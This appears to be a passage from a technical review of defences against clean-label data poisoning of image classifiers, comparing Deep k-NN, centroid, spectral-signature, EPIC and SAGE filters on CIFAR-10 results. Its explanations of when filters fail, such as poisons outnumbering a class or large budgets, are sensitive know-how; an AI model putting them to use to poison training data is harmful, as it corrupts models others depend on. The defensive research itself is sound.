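For feature collision, Peri and colleagues made 16 sets of 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of its target. Their reference model was a small network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. They filtered the data, then trained the victim for ten more epochs from the same clean network. The order matters because retraining would move the poisons back among images with the same label.

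For the convex polytope attack, Peri and colleagues made 102 sets of five poisons. The victim models used eight network designs, all pretrained on 48,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and then trained on 500 more, 50 per class. In both tests, they set k to the number of images per class, 5,000 for feature collision and 50 for convex polytope. They also included a control that removed images at random.

| Filter | Feature-collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Convex polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
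|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Distance to centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% |

Deep k-NN missed one poison in 1,310, but its precision was much lower than its true positive rate. It wrongly removed 0.6% of the 50,000 images, or about 300 clean images for each set of 50 poisons, so about one removed image in seven was a poison. Against the convex polytope attack, it removed about 21 clean images for every five poisons. Filtering still reduced accuracy only slightly, and the victim models reached 93.9% afterward.

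The random control removed ten times as many clean images as the centroid filter and the SVM, so the comparison understates how well they did on feature collision. A random filter that removed 1% of the images would have caught about eight of the 800 poisons. The centroid filter caught about 50 times as many and the SVM about 20 times as many. Both scores helped identify these poisons, but neither filter reliably stopped the attack.

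Peri and colleagues scored only the sets of poisons that had fooled the victim when it trained without a filter. A feature-collision attack works if the collision holds in the victim's network, and poisons that have collided there are the easiest for Deep k-NN to find. The figure of 799 of 800 therefore applies to poisons from successful attacks and may be too high for feature-collision poisons in general. Tests in *SAGE* also counted failed attacks, and in these Deep k-NN removed on average only 34 to 115 of 500 feature-collision poisons, depending on ε, and 19 to 56 of 500 gradient-matching poisons.

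This selection matters less for the polytope attacks. Aghakhani and colleagues tested Deep k-NN on 50 sets of five convex polytope poisons, including the sets that failed. With k at 12 or more, the filter removed 4.96 of the five poisons on average. However, these attacks could change pixels by up to about 25, more than any bound in the *SAGE* tests.

### Why the neighbours' labels are more informative

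A successful feature-collision poison has features that are ordinary for an otter but unusual for its label, "labrador". The centroid filter and the one-class SVM process one class at a time, so they can detect that the poison is far from other labradors but not that it is surrounded by otters. An unusual clean photo of a labrador can be just as far from other labradors.

How many poisons a centroid filter catches depends on how many clean images lie as far from the class centroid as the poisons do. In the feature-collision test, the filter removed 1% of each class, or about 50 images, and there were also about 50 poisons. If just 1% of the roughly 4,950 clean images in the class were as far out as the poisons, the 50 removals would have been split among about 100 images. The filter caught about 25 poisons per set on average. In the convex polytope test, it removed about five images from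 a class of 50 that contained five poisons. With only 45 clean images in that class, 1% is less than one image, and the filter caught nearly every poison.

Peri and colleagues found the centroid filter's success on convex polytope surprising, and the difference in class size probably doesn't fully explain it. The feature-collision victim networks had about 75% test accuracy, compared with about 93% for the convex polytope ones. A weaker network probably spreads each class more widely, which would produce more clean outliers and make the poisons stand out less.

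The SVM has an additional weakness against feature collision. All 50 poisons in a set have the same target, so they lie close together, and each has many close neighbours with its own label, which raises its score. This may be why the SVM removed fewer than half as many of these poisons as the centroid filter did.

Deep k-NN can have the same problem if k is small, because a poison's nearest neighbours may then be other poisons. Peri and colleagues point out that if there are n poisons near the target, choosing k greater than 2n prevents the poisons from being a majority of the neighbours. A poison could still stay in the data without a majority, because "labrador" could be the most common label with fewer than half the votes if the other neighbours were spread across several classes. In their data, though, the neighbours nearly always came from just two classes, the poison's and the target's.

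If k is much larger than the number of images in a class, an ordinary otter photo's k neighbours will include images from nearby classes, which can lower accuracy. In the convex polytope tests, accuracy dropped slightly once k exceeded twice the class size and sharply beyond four times. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k between one and two times the class size, which a defender can do without knowing the number of poisons.

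### When there are more poisons

The attacker's budget affects the centroid filter in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose a share p of the images labelled "labrador" are poisons, and the average poison lies a vector d away from the average clean labrador. The class centroid includes the poisons, so it moves by p·d towards them. The average clean image is then p‖d‖ from the centroid and the average poison is (1 − p)‖d‖ from it. If the two groups are equally spread out around their own averages, the poisons' mean squared distance to the centroid exceeds that of the clean images by

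(1 − p)²‖d‖² − p²‖d‖² = (1 − 2p)‖d‖²

The gap is 0.98‖d‖² when 1% of the class is poisoned, 0.8‖d‖² at 10%, 0.2‖d‖² at 40% and zero at 50%. Above 50%, the clean images are on average farther from the centroid than the poisons, so the filter removes mostly clean images.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested both filters against bullseye polytope, in which the target is at the average of the poisons. They used 50 targets and eight victim networks, again with 50 training images per class. The table gives averages for some of their settings.

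| Poisons per target | Filter | Poisons removed | All images removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0 | 0 | 42.5% |
| 5 | Deep k-NN, k = 1 | 3.18 | 36 | 20.5% |
| 5 | Deep k-NN, k = 10 | 4.97 | 26 | 0% |
| 5 | Centroid, 10% of each class | 4.96 | 50 | 0.25% |
| 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 57.75% |
| 10 | Deep k-NN, k = 10 | 6.53 | 28 | 26.5% |
| 10 | Deep k-NN, k = 22 | 9.91 | 31 | 0.25% |
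| 10 | Centroid, 10% of each class | 5.00 | 50 | 37.5% |
| 10 | Centroid, 20% of each class | 9.93 | 100 | 0.25% |

Both results for ten poisons fit the reasoning above. Deep k-NN needed a k of about twice the number of poisons. At the 10% setting, all five images the centroid filter removed from the poisoned class were poisons, so it ranked the poisons correctly. But a defender doesn't know how many poisons there are or which class contains them. To remove all ten, she has to remove a fifth of every class.

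With 25 poisons, half of the images in the poisoned class were poisons, and the centroid filter barely helped. Removing 20 images from each class, 40% of the dataset, lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. That is too few to remove all 25 poisons, even with a perfect ranking, and at this share the formula predicts no gap between poisons and clean images to rank them by. Aghakhani and colleagues add that removing clean images makes the surviving poisons more important in training.

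Deep k-NN still caught the 25 poisons when k was about 50. It fails when the poisons outnumber the images in the target's true class, because too few images from that class are nearby to outvote them. Aghakhani and colleagues found that in that case most poisons went undetected and the attack still worked.

Peri and colleagues found that Deep k-NN, with k at 100, became less reliable when the target's class had less than 70% as many images as the others. Copying the images in that class until all the classes were the same size restored nearly perfect protection, since every copy adds a vote. This works if the poisons don't outnumber the images in the class after copying.

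The target may also belong to none of the classifier's classes. Aghakhani and colleagues used photos of flowers as targets and tried to make a classifier with no flower class label them as ships. Setting k = 50 completely stopped the attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 target, but the attack still succeeded 66% of the time with flower targets. Stopping it required a k above 150 and the removal of more than 70 of the 500 images, 45 of them clean. The poisons' neighbours didn't belong to any single class that could outvote them.

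### Gradient matching in the victim's features

Geiping and colleagues tested outlier filtering against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with ε = 16 and a 4% budget, and averaged the results over six poisoning runs. They don't specify the outlier score in their table, but the plot they use to explain the result shows each image's distance to its class centroid in the victim model's feature space. The victim was trained from scratch on the poisoned data, so these features came from a poisoned model.

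A 4% budget on 50,000 images is 2,000 poisons, and gradient matching takes all of them from the class the attacker wants the model to predict. That class has 5,000 images, so 40% of it was poisoned. This matches the random row in the table, where 200 of the 500 removed images are poisons.

| Removed from the poisoned class | Poisons | Clean images | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
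| 500 images, by outlier score | 248 | 252 | 12.4% | 8.4% |
| 500 images, at random | 200 | 300 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 images, by outlier score | 467 | 533 | 23.4% | 17.8% |
| 1,000 images, at random | 400 | 600 | 20% | 20% |

The score carries some information, but the signal is very weak. A random draw of 500 images from this class would usually contain about 180 to 220 poisons, so an average of 248 over six runs is hard to attribute to chance. If the scores of the poisons and the clean images followed bell curves of equal width, these rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.56. The frequency detector described earlier reached 0.98 at the same ε, so poisons made by the same method can be very unusual in their fine texture and almost ordinary in the victim's features.

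A 1% budget is more common in these tests. Suppose the true and false positive rates stay the same, with 500 poisons among the 5,000 images of the class. At the first threshold, the filter would remove 62 poisons and 378 clean images. At the second, it would remove 117 poisons and 800 clean images, leaving 383 poisons in the data. The defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so she would have to filter the other nine classes as well. At a false positive rate of 8.4%, the first threshold would remove another 3,780 clean images, so only 1.5% of all the removed images would be poisons.

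The rates might differ at a smaller budget, however. By the formula above, poisoning 40% of a class makes it hard for a centroid filter to work. If the poisons were displaced by the same vector d, poisoning only 10% of the class would make the gap in squared distance four times as large. Geiping and colleagues' test therefore probably understates how well the same filter would work against a smaller budget. But if the poisons are hardly displaced at all, as their plot suggests, a smaller budget would make little difference.

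### Why the objectives leave different traces

A successful feature collision puts each poison among images with a different label, and Deep k-NN looks for this mismatch. Any change that hides the poison from Deep k-NN on the same network, such as moving it back towards images that share its label, also weakens the collision.

Gradient matching constrains only the sum of the poisons' gradients, but the part of that sum that belongs to the last layer does put some pressure on the features. Suppose that the model gives poison i a probability of 1 − rᵢ for "labrador" and the remaining rᵢ for "otter", and let hᵢ be the poison's features. The poison's last-layer gradient is then rᵢhᵢ in the weights for "otter" and −rᵢhᵢ in the weights for "labrador". The gradient of the target, mislabelled as a labrador, has the same pattern, with the target's features h in place of hᵢ. The two gradients point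 the same way in the last layer if

Σ rᵢhᵢ points in the same direction as h

If the victim trains only the last layer, matching gradients is roughly the same as surrounding the target in feature space, as in a polytope attack, where a weighted average of the poisons' features equals the target's. The poisons as a group should therefore be shifted towards the target.

When a network is trained from scratch, the last layer is only a small part of what the attacker matches. A ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes has about 11 million weights, of which about 5,000 are in the last layer. The last layer may account for a larger share of the gradient's length than of the weights, but the attacker can still lower the objective by changing how a poison affects the earlier layers, without moving the poison's features towards the otter's.

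The victim's training may also remove some of the trace, as it does when retraining returns a feature-collision poison to its own class. Geiping and colleagues measured the distance between the poisons and the target in the victim's feature space too and found no feature collision, so their result could come from the objective, the victim's training, or both. To separate the two, a defender would need to measure the same poisons on a clean network.

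### A longer description of each image

In *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini measured gradient-matching poisons on a clean network, but only in transfer learning. They argue that any successful attack has to push a poison towards the target's class throughout the network, so a filter should look at more than the penultimate layer.

Their filter uses batch normalisation layers, which many image networks contain. These layers rescale the output of each channel, and a channel is one of the many pattern detectors within a layer. The filter works as follows:

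1. Pass an image through the frozen pretrained network. At each batch normalisation layer, record the mean and variance of every channel's output over the image. Together, these numbers form the image's characteristic vector.
2. Compute the same means and variances over all the images with a given label, poisons included, to get a centroid for each class.
3. Compare the image with every class centroid, using a weighted sum of cosine distances over the layers.
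4. Remove the image if the nearest centroid belongs to a class other than its label.

A ResNet-18 has about 4,800 channels with batch normalisation, so a characteristic vector contains about 9,600 numbers, two per channel, compared with only 512 in the penultimate layer. The defender doesn't need a set of trusted images.

De Gaspari and colleagues compared this filter with Deep k-NN and with spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry designed in 2018 to detect backdoors. Spectral signatures subtracts the average from the features of each class and finds the direction in which they vary most. An image's score is its squared distance from the class average along that direction, and the method removes the images with the highest scores.

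The victims used four pretrained network designs and trained a new last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 per class. The attacker perturbed photos of ships so that the victim would classify a photo of a frog as a ship. The poison budget was 14%, and ε ranged from 10 to 30. Like Peri and colleagues, De Gaspari and colleagues counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence, so the undefended success rate was 100%. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering, averaged over the four designs, with the victim's test accuracy in brackets. Accuracy with clean data was 89.6%.

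| Attack | Deep k-NN | Spectral signatures | Characteristic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8.4% (89.5%) | 2.9% (85.1%) | 2.9% (89.6%) |
| Bullseye polytope | 66.1% (87.4%) | 55.4% (67.0%) | 4.2% (89.6%) |
| Gradient matching | 47.7% (87.4%) | 66.0% (64.6%) | 4.0% (89.6%) |

The characteristic vectors stopped almost all of the attacks without reducing accuracy. In a second test, De Gaspari and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, and the attack success rates with their filter were 0%, 4.4% and 2.2%. These results are strong, but they come from one pair of classes and 30 target photos. The tables also don't show how many poisons or clean images each filter removed, so the new filter's true positive rate is unknown, though the unchanged accuracy suggests that it removed few useful images.

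In De Gaspari and colleagues' results, spectral signatures did well only against feature collision, stopping it about as often as their own filter did. Spectral signatures failed against bullseye polytope and gradient matching, and also lowered the victim's accuracy by more than 20 points. The feature-collision result contradicts *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, which says these poisons defeat plain spectral filters because they lie on or near the region that ordinary data occupies. *SAGE* didn't include spectral signatures in its comparison on the triggerless attacks.

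### What the 14% budget does to the comparison

The poison budget in these tests favours the new filter. With 500 training images, 14% is about 70 poisons, more than the 50 clean frogs. Aghakhani and colleagues had already shown that Deep k-NN fails in this situation, because the poisons outvote the images in the target's class. In their own CINIC-10 test, De Gaspari and colleagues varied the number of poisons and found that Deep k-NN was generally effective at lower budgets.

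The poisons also outnumber the clean ships, of which there are at most 50. Spectral signatures measures distance from the class average along one direction, so the formula for the centroid filter applies if that direction runs from the clean ships to the poisons. With more than half of the class poisoned, the clean ships would score higher on average than the poisons, and the filter would remove the clean ships first. This could explain much of the lost accuracy. De Gaspari and colleagues also note that the filter discards more of the training data as the budget grows. It still worked on feature collision, perhaps because many of those poisons had hardly moved in feature space, so fewer than half of the images labelled "ship" were displaced.

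Comparing an image with the centroids of all the classes is less sensitive to the number of poisons. Suppose the poisons sit exactly at the frog centroid, a distance ‖d‖ from the average clean ship, and make up a fraction p of the images labelled "ship". They pull the ship centroid towards the frogs, but each poison is still (1 − p)‖d‖ from it and at distance zero from the frog centroid, so it remains closer to the frogs for any p below 1. A typical clean ship is p‖d‖ from the ship centroid and ‖d‖ from the frog centroid, so the filter keeps it. Part of the advantage in the table could therefore come from this way of comparing classes, and the same rule might do well with penultimate-layer features alone, though De Gaspari and colleagues didn't test that combination.

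### Two different findings on gradient matching

De Gaspari and colleagues plotted the distance from the ship centroid for 200 poisons and 200 clean ships, and the two groups hardly overlapped for any of the three attacks. The gradient-matching poisons covered almost exactly the same region as the clean frogs. Geiping and colleagues, by contrast, found that gradient-matching poisons were distributed much like clean images of their own class.

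Both findings can be true because the measurements differ in several ways:

- De Gaspari and colleagues used a clean pretrained network, while Geiping and colleagues used a victim that had trained on the poisons.
- The victims in the first study trained only a last layer, and those in the second trained every weight from scratch.
- The first study used statistics from many layers, and the second used penultimate-layer features.

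The last-layer calculation above is a reason to expect a stronger trace in transfer learning, and Deep k-NN's success at low budgets suggests that penultimate-layer features already contain some of that trace. But no experiment changes only one of these conditions, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

In the plots, the poisons that overlapped with clean ships were mostly ones that failed to poison a model trained on them. A considerable share of the feature-collision poisons overlapped and failed in this way, but almost none of the gradient-matching ones did. A filter that misses such poisons has a lower true positive rate but may still stop the attack. This is one reason to be careful when comparing the counts from Peri and colleagues, who included only successful sets, with counts from tests that include every attempt.

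De Gaspari and colleagues' method needs a pretrained network, and they leave from-scratch training to future work. A defender who trains from scratch could still use a separate clean network to compute the characteristic vectors. But it is unclear whether gradient-matching poisons built for from-scratch training would stand out in that network, because the attacker would have matched the gradients of all the layers instead of just the last one.

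## What exposes some of these points: isolated gradients and verified examples

Two methods separate clean-label poisons from clean images much better than most of the filters described so far, and both use information that a plain outlier filter lacks. EPIC (Yang et al., 2022) repeatedly compares the gradients of the training images while the victim model trains. *SAGE* (2026) compares every training image with a handful that an expert has already confirmed to be clean or poisoned.

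### Most poisons in a from-scratch attack do little

EPIC builds on the finding that only about 40 of 500 gradient-matching poisons are effective in from-scratch training, compared with about 450 for bullseye polytope in transfer learning. Yang and colleagues call a set of poisons effective if the attack succeeds with only those poisons in the data and fails without them.

*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, a follow-up by the same group, illustrates why the two numbers differ so much. The researchers varied each image's pixels in two random directions and plotted how well its gradient matched the mislabelled target's. Some images had narrow valleys nearby where the match was much better, and others had none. An attacker who picks base images at random will mostly pick images without a valley within the perturbation bound.

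If the valleys are narrow, a little noise should push a poison out of one. One defence adds noise to every training image, part of it chosen to leave the model's predictions unchanged and part of it random. In 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets with ε = 16, it cut the success rate of gradient matching from 75% to 0%, and test accuracy fell from 93.50% to 91.52%. The defence removes no images, so the defender never learns which were poisons. The same paper reports that a model's output varies a lot very close to a poison. That variation might make a useful score, but the paper doesn't use it to filter images.

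The smallest subset of poisons that works may not be the only one. On ImageNet, the gradient-matching attack by Geiping and colleagues survived the random removal of half the training data in all five runs. If the attack had needed all of one fixed group of 40 poisons, a random half of the data would have kept the whole group about once in a trillion tries. Other poisons must therefore be able to replace the lost ones, at least on ImageNet, so a defender can't assume that removing a few key images will always stop the attack.

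### Why their gradients end up alone

Yang and colleagues argue that effective poisons become isolated in gradient space, meaning that few images in their class have similar gradients. A poisoned labrador photo starts with much the same gradient as other labrador photos. As the network trains, the gradient of an effective poison moves towards that of the otter mislabelled as a labrador. Each poison starts from a different photo and its gradient takes a different path, so for a while that gradient resembles neither those of ordinary labradors nor those of other effective poisons.

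The attacker can only partly turn the gradients of ineffective poisons towards the target's. This makes them more like one another, and they end up in larger clusters within the labrador class.

Gradient matching only needs the sum of the poisons' gradients to point the right way, so each one can point partly towards the otter's gradient and still be unlike the others. Suppose each poison's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the otter's, and the gradients are otherwise unrelated. The cosine between any two poisons' gradients is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which puts them about 85 degrees apart. If 40 such gradients have equal length, their sum is only 27 degrees from the otter's.

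Yang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with gradient-matching poisons. The effective poisons' gradients became more similar to the target's during training, but they became very different from each other after a few epochs, before the model misclassified the target. By epoch 10, most of the effective poisons had no similar images in their class, and most of the rest were isolated by epoch 20. In transfer learning with bullseye polytope, the same thing happened in epochs 1 and 2. These plots show a few training runs, so they illustrate the argument but don't establish how often it holds.

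### How EPIC finds isolated images

EPIC removes images during training in these steps:

1. Train the network on all the data for a warm-up period, which was 10 to 30 epochs in the main from-scratch tests.
2. In each class, choose a fixed number of medoids. These are images whose gradients together represent the class well, so that the total distance from every image to its nearest medoid is small. The exact best choice is too hard to compute, so EPIC adds one medoid at a time, always taking the one that helps most.
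3. Assign every image in the class to the medoid with the closest gradient.
4. Remove every medoid that has no other image assigned to it.
5. Train on the remaining images for a few more epochs, then repeat from step 2.

Suppose a class has six images whose gradients are single numbers, 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 30. With three medoids, EPIC chooses one from the group 0, 1 and 2, one from the pair 10 and 11, and 30. Only 30 has no followers, so EPIC removes it. With four medoids, the extra one has to come from the group or the pair, which leaves at least one ordinary image without followers too. So the number of medoids affects how many clean images EPIC removes. Yang and colleagues set it to 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set.

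Real gradients contain many more numbers, and comparing them in full for 50,000 images would be very slow. EPIC uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's input, which has 512 numbers in a ResNet-18 and captures most of the variation in gradient norm.

With an ordinary last layer, this shorter gradient is the output error (the predicted probabilities minus the label) multiplied by the layer's weights. Two labrador photos that get the same predicted probabilities therefore have the same gradient in EPIC's comparison, whatever they look like. In effect, EPIC groups the images in a class by the model's output error on them.

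EPIC looks for isolated gradients, so it can catch images that a loss filter misses. Suppose the model gives both a clean labrador photo and a poison labeled "labrador" a probability of 0.6 for "labrador", but puts the other 0.4 on "golden retriever" for the clean photo and on "otter" for the poison. Both have a loss of 0.51. But many clean labradors look a bit like golden retrievers and few look like otters, so the poison's gradient is more likely to be isolated. In their slides on EPIC, Yang and colleagues say that a filter that drops high-loss images removes equal shares of clean images and effective poisons, which is no better than chance.

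It also suggests why EPIC has to catch a poison while the model is still getting it partly wrong. Once the model fits the poison almost perfectly, the poison's output error is close to zero, like that of any labrador image the model has learned well, and little sets it apart.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about training on the reduced data. Assuming the gradient can't be small while the loss is large, it bounds how far the training loss can drift from that of ordinary training, given how much the removals change the gradient. The defender has to measure that change, because the proof doesn't limit it. The theorem doesn't show whether the removed images are poisons, and it doesn't bound test accuracy.

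### Where EPIC's claims hold up

Yang and colleagues report that EPIC stops several attacks with only a slight loss of accuracy. Two later groups also tested it. In the table, the results from Yang and colleagues and from SAGE are for ε = 8, except that Yang and colleagues ran feature collision with its original pixel penalty instead of a hard bound. The rows for De Gaspari and colleagues come from the transfer-learning tests described earlier, which counted only attacks that worked without a defence. These rows use EPIC with medoids at 10% and the same type of optimiser as Yang and colleagues.

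| Test | Attack | Attack success, without and with EPIC | Test accuracy, without and with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, from scratch | Gradient matching | 45%, 1% | 94.95%, 90.26% |
| Yang and colleagues, transfer | Bullseye polytope | 86%, 1% | 94.69%, 94.80% |
| Yang and colleagues, transfer | Feature collision | 40%, 0% | 94.68%, 94.81% |
| SAGE, from scratch | Gradient matching | 75%, 10% | 94.87%, 87.87% |
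| SAGE, transfer | Bullseye polytope | 100%, 10% | 94.57%, 94.66% |
| SAGE, transfer | Feature collision | 15%, 0% | 94.60%, 94.65% |
| De Gaspari and colleagues, transfer on 500 images | Gradient matching | 100%, 0% | 89.45%, 73.04% |
| De Gaspari and colleagues, transfer on 500 images | Bullseye polytope | 100%, 0% | 89.45%, 73.90% |
| De Gaspari and colleagues, transfer on 500 images | Feature collision | 100%, 0% | 89.45%, 72.69% |

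EPIC stopped these attacks in all three sets of tests, and it also worked against larger perturbations. At ε = 16, it cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 10% with medoids at 10%, and to 0% with medoids at 20%.

The claim about accuracy holds only in some settings. Even in Yang and colleagues' own from-scratch test, test error nearly doubled, from 5.05% to 9.74%. In the SAGE test, EPIC discarded more than a third of the training set. The SAGE paper doesn't report the number of medoids, so the two tests may have used different settings.

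EPIC discarded 19,405 images, including only 58 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons. Removing the same number at random would have caught about 194, so EPIC's true positive rate was much worse than chance. Yet the attack succeeded in only two of 20 trials. Yang and colleagues' argument can explain this. If the 460 or so ineffective poisons cluster together, EPIC should keep them more often than it keeps ordinary images, while the 40 or so effective ones could all be among the 58 it discarded. Nobody checked whether they were, and the model also lost seven points of accuracy, which could have disrupted the attack in other ways.

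In the SAGE transfer-learning tests, EPIC removed 78% of the feature-collision poisons and 90% of the bullseye polytope poisons, along with 18% of the clean images. The 90% matches the share of poisons that Yang and colleagues found effective in transfer learning. This gives their account some independent support, since the SAGE tests counted poisons regardless of whether they were effective.

Removing thousands of images didn't hurt accuracy in these transfer-learning tests, but when De Gaspari and colleagues ran EPIC, removing images hurt accuracy a lot. They attribute the difference to the data. Yang and colleagues trained the new last layer on the same CIFAR-10 images they had used to pretrain the rest of the network, while De Gaspari and colleagues used 500 images the network had never seen.

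A network already fits the images it trained on, so their output errors are close to zero and their gradients lie close together. Poisons then stand out, and the clean images that EPIC removes are mostly ones the model doesn't need. New images have more varied errors, so many clean ones end up isolated. There are also only 50 per class, so removing just one from a class each round would leave 10 after 40 rounds. With medoids at 30%, De Gaspari and colleagues saw accuracy fall as low as 16%, which leaves a model of little use even if the attack fails.

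Yang and colleagues also compared EPIC with spectral signatures, which the SAGE tests did not include. In 200 epochs of from-scratch training, spectral signatures cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 10%, with accuracy at 92.99%. EPIC with medoids at 10% cut the success rate to 2.3%, with accuracy at 92.50%. Spectral signatures had failed in De Gaspari and colleagues' small transfer-learning test, but here they stopped most of the attacks, with 5,000 images per class and at most 10% of each class poisoned.

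### Comparing each image with a few verified ones

SAGE needs some images known to be clean and a network other than the victim, while EPIC needs neither. By default, SAGE's verified set contains two clean images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two confirmed poisons. A classifier trained on these 22 images would overfit badly, so SAGE fits nothing to them and instead measures how similar each remaining image is to each verified one.

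The measurement uses a separate network, the feature extractor, which turns an image into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes that they kept apart from the attacked datasets. Each training step used 800 photos, eight per class. The researchers gave the network the labels of 200 photos, had it predict the other 600 labels from those photos' similarity to the first 200, and adjusted its weights to improve the predictions. This teaches the network to produce similar numbers for images of the same kind.

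To filter CIFAR-10, the defender freezes the extractor and applies the same rule with the verified set in place of the labelled photos. Let sim(i, j) be the cosine similarity between the features of training image i and verified image j, and let gⱼ be 1 if image j is a verified poison and 0 if it is clean. The score of image i is

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

where the sums run over the verified set. The constant τ sets how strongly the most similar verified images dominate. The score is a weighted share of poisons, between 0 and 1, and SAGE removes the image if the score is 0.5 or more.

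Suppose an image has cosine similarity a to both verified poisons and b to all 20 clean images. The score reaches 0.5 when 2·exp(τa) equals 20·exp(τb), so a must exceed b by ln(10)/τ. If τ is 13, that gap is 0.18. If τ is 3.5, it is 0.66, which is very large for cosines. *SAGE* gives both values of τ for what looks like the same extractor, so it isn't clear how strict the filter was.

In practice, the filter's quality depends on how well it separates poisoned labradors from clean ones, because a poisoned labrador will look more like a labrador than like a ship. The thousands of other clean labradors have to be more similar to the two clean labradors in the verified set, and the other poisons have to be more similar to the two verified poisons.

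### What SAGE removes, compared with other filters

The SAGE tests used 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets for each attack at each of three perturbation bounds (8, 16 and 22), with 500 poisons per dataset. In every setting, the filter found at least 480 poisons on average and discarded less than 2% of the training data. After filtering, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

The table shows the results at ε = 16. Each cell gives the average number of poisons removed, the average number of clean images removed and the attack success rate.

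| Filter | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 25% | 0, 0, 100% | 0, 0, 95% |
| SAGE | 497, 272, 0% | 496, 336, 0% | 480, 417, 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 85, 188, 10% | 176, 188, 0% | 39, 186, 10% |
| EPIC | 454, 8,736, 0% | 481, 8,756, 15% | 60, 20,115, 5% |
| META-SIFT, lowest-ranked 1,000 images | 42, 958, 25% | 84, 916, 35% | 51, 949, 40% |

SAGE found almost every poison and removed fewer than 1% of the clean images. About half of the images it removed were poisons, a much higher precision than any other filter in this comparison had on gradient matching. Zeng and colleagues designed META-SIFT to pick out a small clean subset, but for the META-SIFT row the researchers discarded the images at the other end of its ranking.

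Surprisingly, a network trained on clean photos of other classes can tell a poisoned labrador from a clean one. The researchers explain this only in general terms, saying that the extractor learned from diverse classes and that the datasets look alike. One possible reason is that perturbations made on one network often affect others, and all 500 poisons here share a base class and a target, so they may all shift in a similar direction. The frequency detector's success on gradient matching suggests another possible reason, that the extractor picks up the poisons' unusual fine texture. Either would make the poisons resemble each other, which is enough for the rule to work.

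The attack success rates in the table are harder to interpret than the counts. For gradient matching, Deep k-NN removed 225 images, less than half a percent of the data, but test accuracy fell from 94.86% to 90.07%. Removing so few images shouldn't lower accuracy that much. All the defended from-scratch models in these tests lost a similar amount or more, so they may have trained differently from the undefended ones in some other way, which could also have weakened the attack.

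Here, Deep k-NN seemed to cut the success of gradient matching from 95% to 10% while missing 461 of the 500 poisons. Other tests also suggest that it offers little protection. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, the success rate was 75% with and without it, and Yang and colleagues measured 25% without it and 21% with it. The count of 480 poisons found by SAGE is stronger evidence than these success rates because it doesn't depend on how the victim was trained.

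The rates also come from only 20 trials each, so even when no attack succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

SAGE did less well outside this setting. On TinyImageNet, it removed 126 of 250 bullseye polytope poisons and 61 clean images, and attack success fell from 30% to 10% (from six of 20 trials to two). In the same test, EPIC removed 40,036 of the 100,000 images, including 87 poisons, and the attack still succeeded 30% of the time. On four clean-label backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE lowered the success rate from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, did slightly better than SAGE on Narcissus, but the other three attacks still succeeded between 56% and 90% of the time.

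### How many verified examples it takes

SAGE needs at least one verified poison, because without any, every gⱼ and therefore every score would be 0. Two were enough to find most of the poisons from all three attacks at ε = 8 if the verified clean images covered every class equally. With clean images drawn at random, SAGE needed about five verified poisons to find a similar number.

The random draws also caused many more false alarms. With balanced classes, SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images in this comparison, and with random ones it removed 1,500 to 2,200. (The main tests at ε = 8, which also used balanced classes, removed between 347 and 506, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.)

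Balance matters because a random sample of clean images can miss a class. If the defender picks 20 clean images at random from ten equal classes, each class has a 12% chance of being left out, so on average about one class is missing. If the missing class is labradors and the two verified poisons are altered labradors, the poisons are the only labradors in the verified set, and SAGE will probably flag thousands of clean labradors because they resemble the poisons.

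More verified poisons also make the filter flag images more readily. With 20 clean images and five poisons, the similarity gap needed to flag an image falls from ln(10)/τ to ln(4)/τ, or from 0.18 to 0.11 if τ is 13. An extra poison helps both by covering more of the region where poisons lie and by lowering the threshold for every image, including clean ones.

### Where verified poisons would come from

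An outlier filter needs only the training data and perhaps a network. EPIC also needs control over the training run, enough images in each class and a warm-up that ends before the poisons take effect. SAGE needs an extractor trained on separate data and two images confirmed to be poisons. Confirming the poisons is the hardest of these requirements to meet in a clean-label attack.

A defender could ask people to look for poisons. With a 1% poison budget, 200 randomly chosen images contain two poisons on average. But at the error rates Zeng and colleagues measured for image-only backdoors, professional inspectors would need to check at least 1,400 images to catch two poisons, and they would also flag about 130 clean images. The defender could not tell which two of the 130 or so flagged images to use.

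A better source is an attack that has already succeeded. If the deployed model calls the otter photo a labrador and somebody notices, she can trace the error back to the training images that caused it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two such methods. Poison Forensics repeatedly clusters and prunes the training data until the responsible images remain. GAS estimates each image's influence, meaning how much training on it contributed to the wrong answer. The paper finds that both work less well when the training data is unbalanced.

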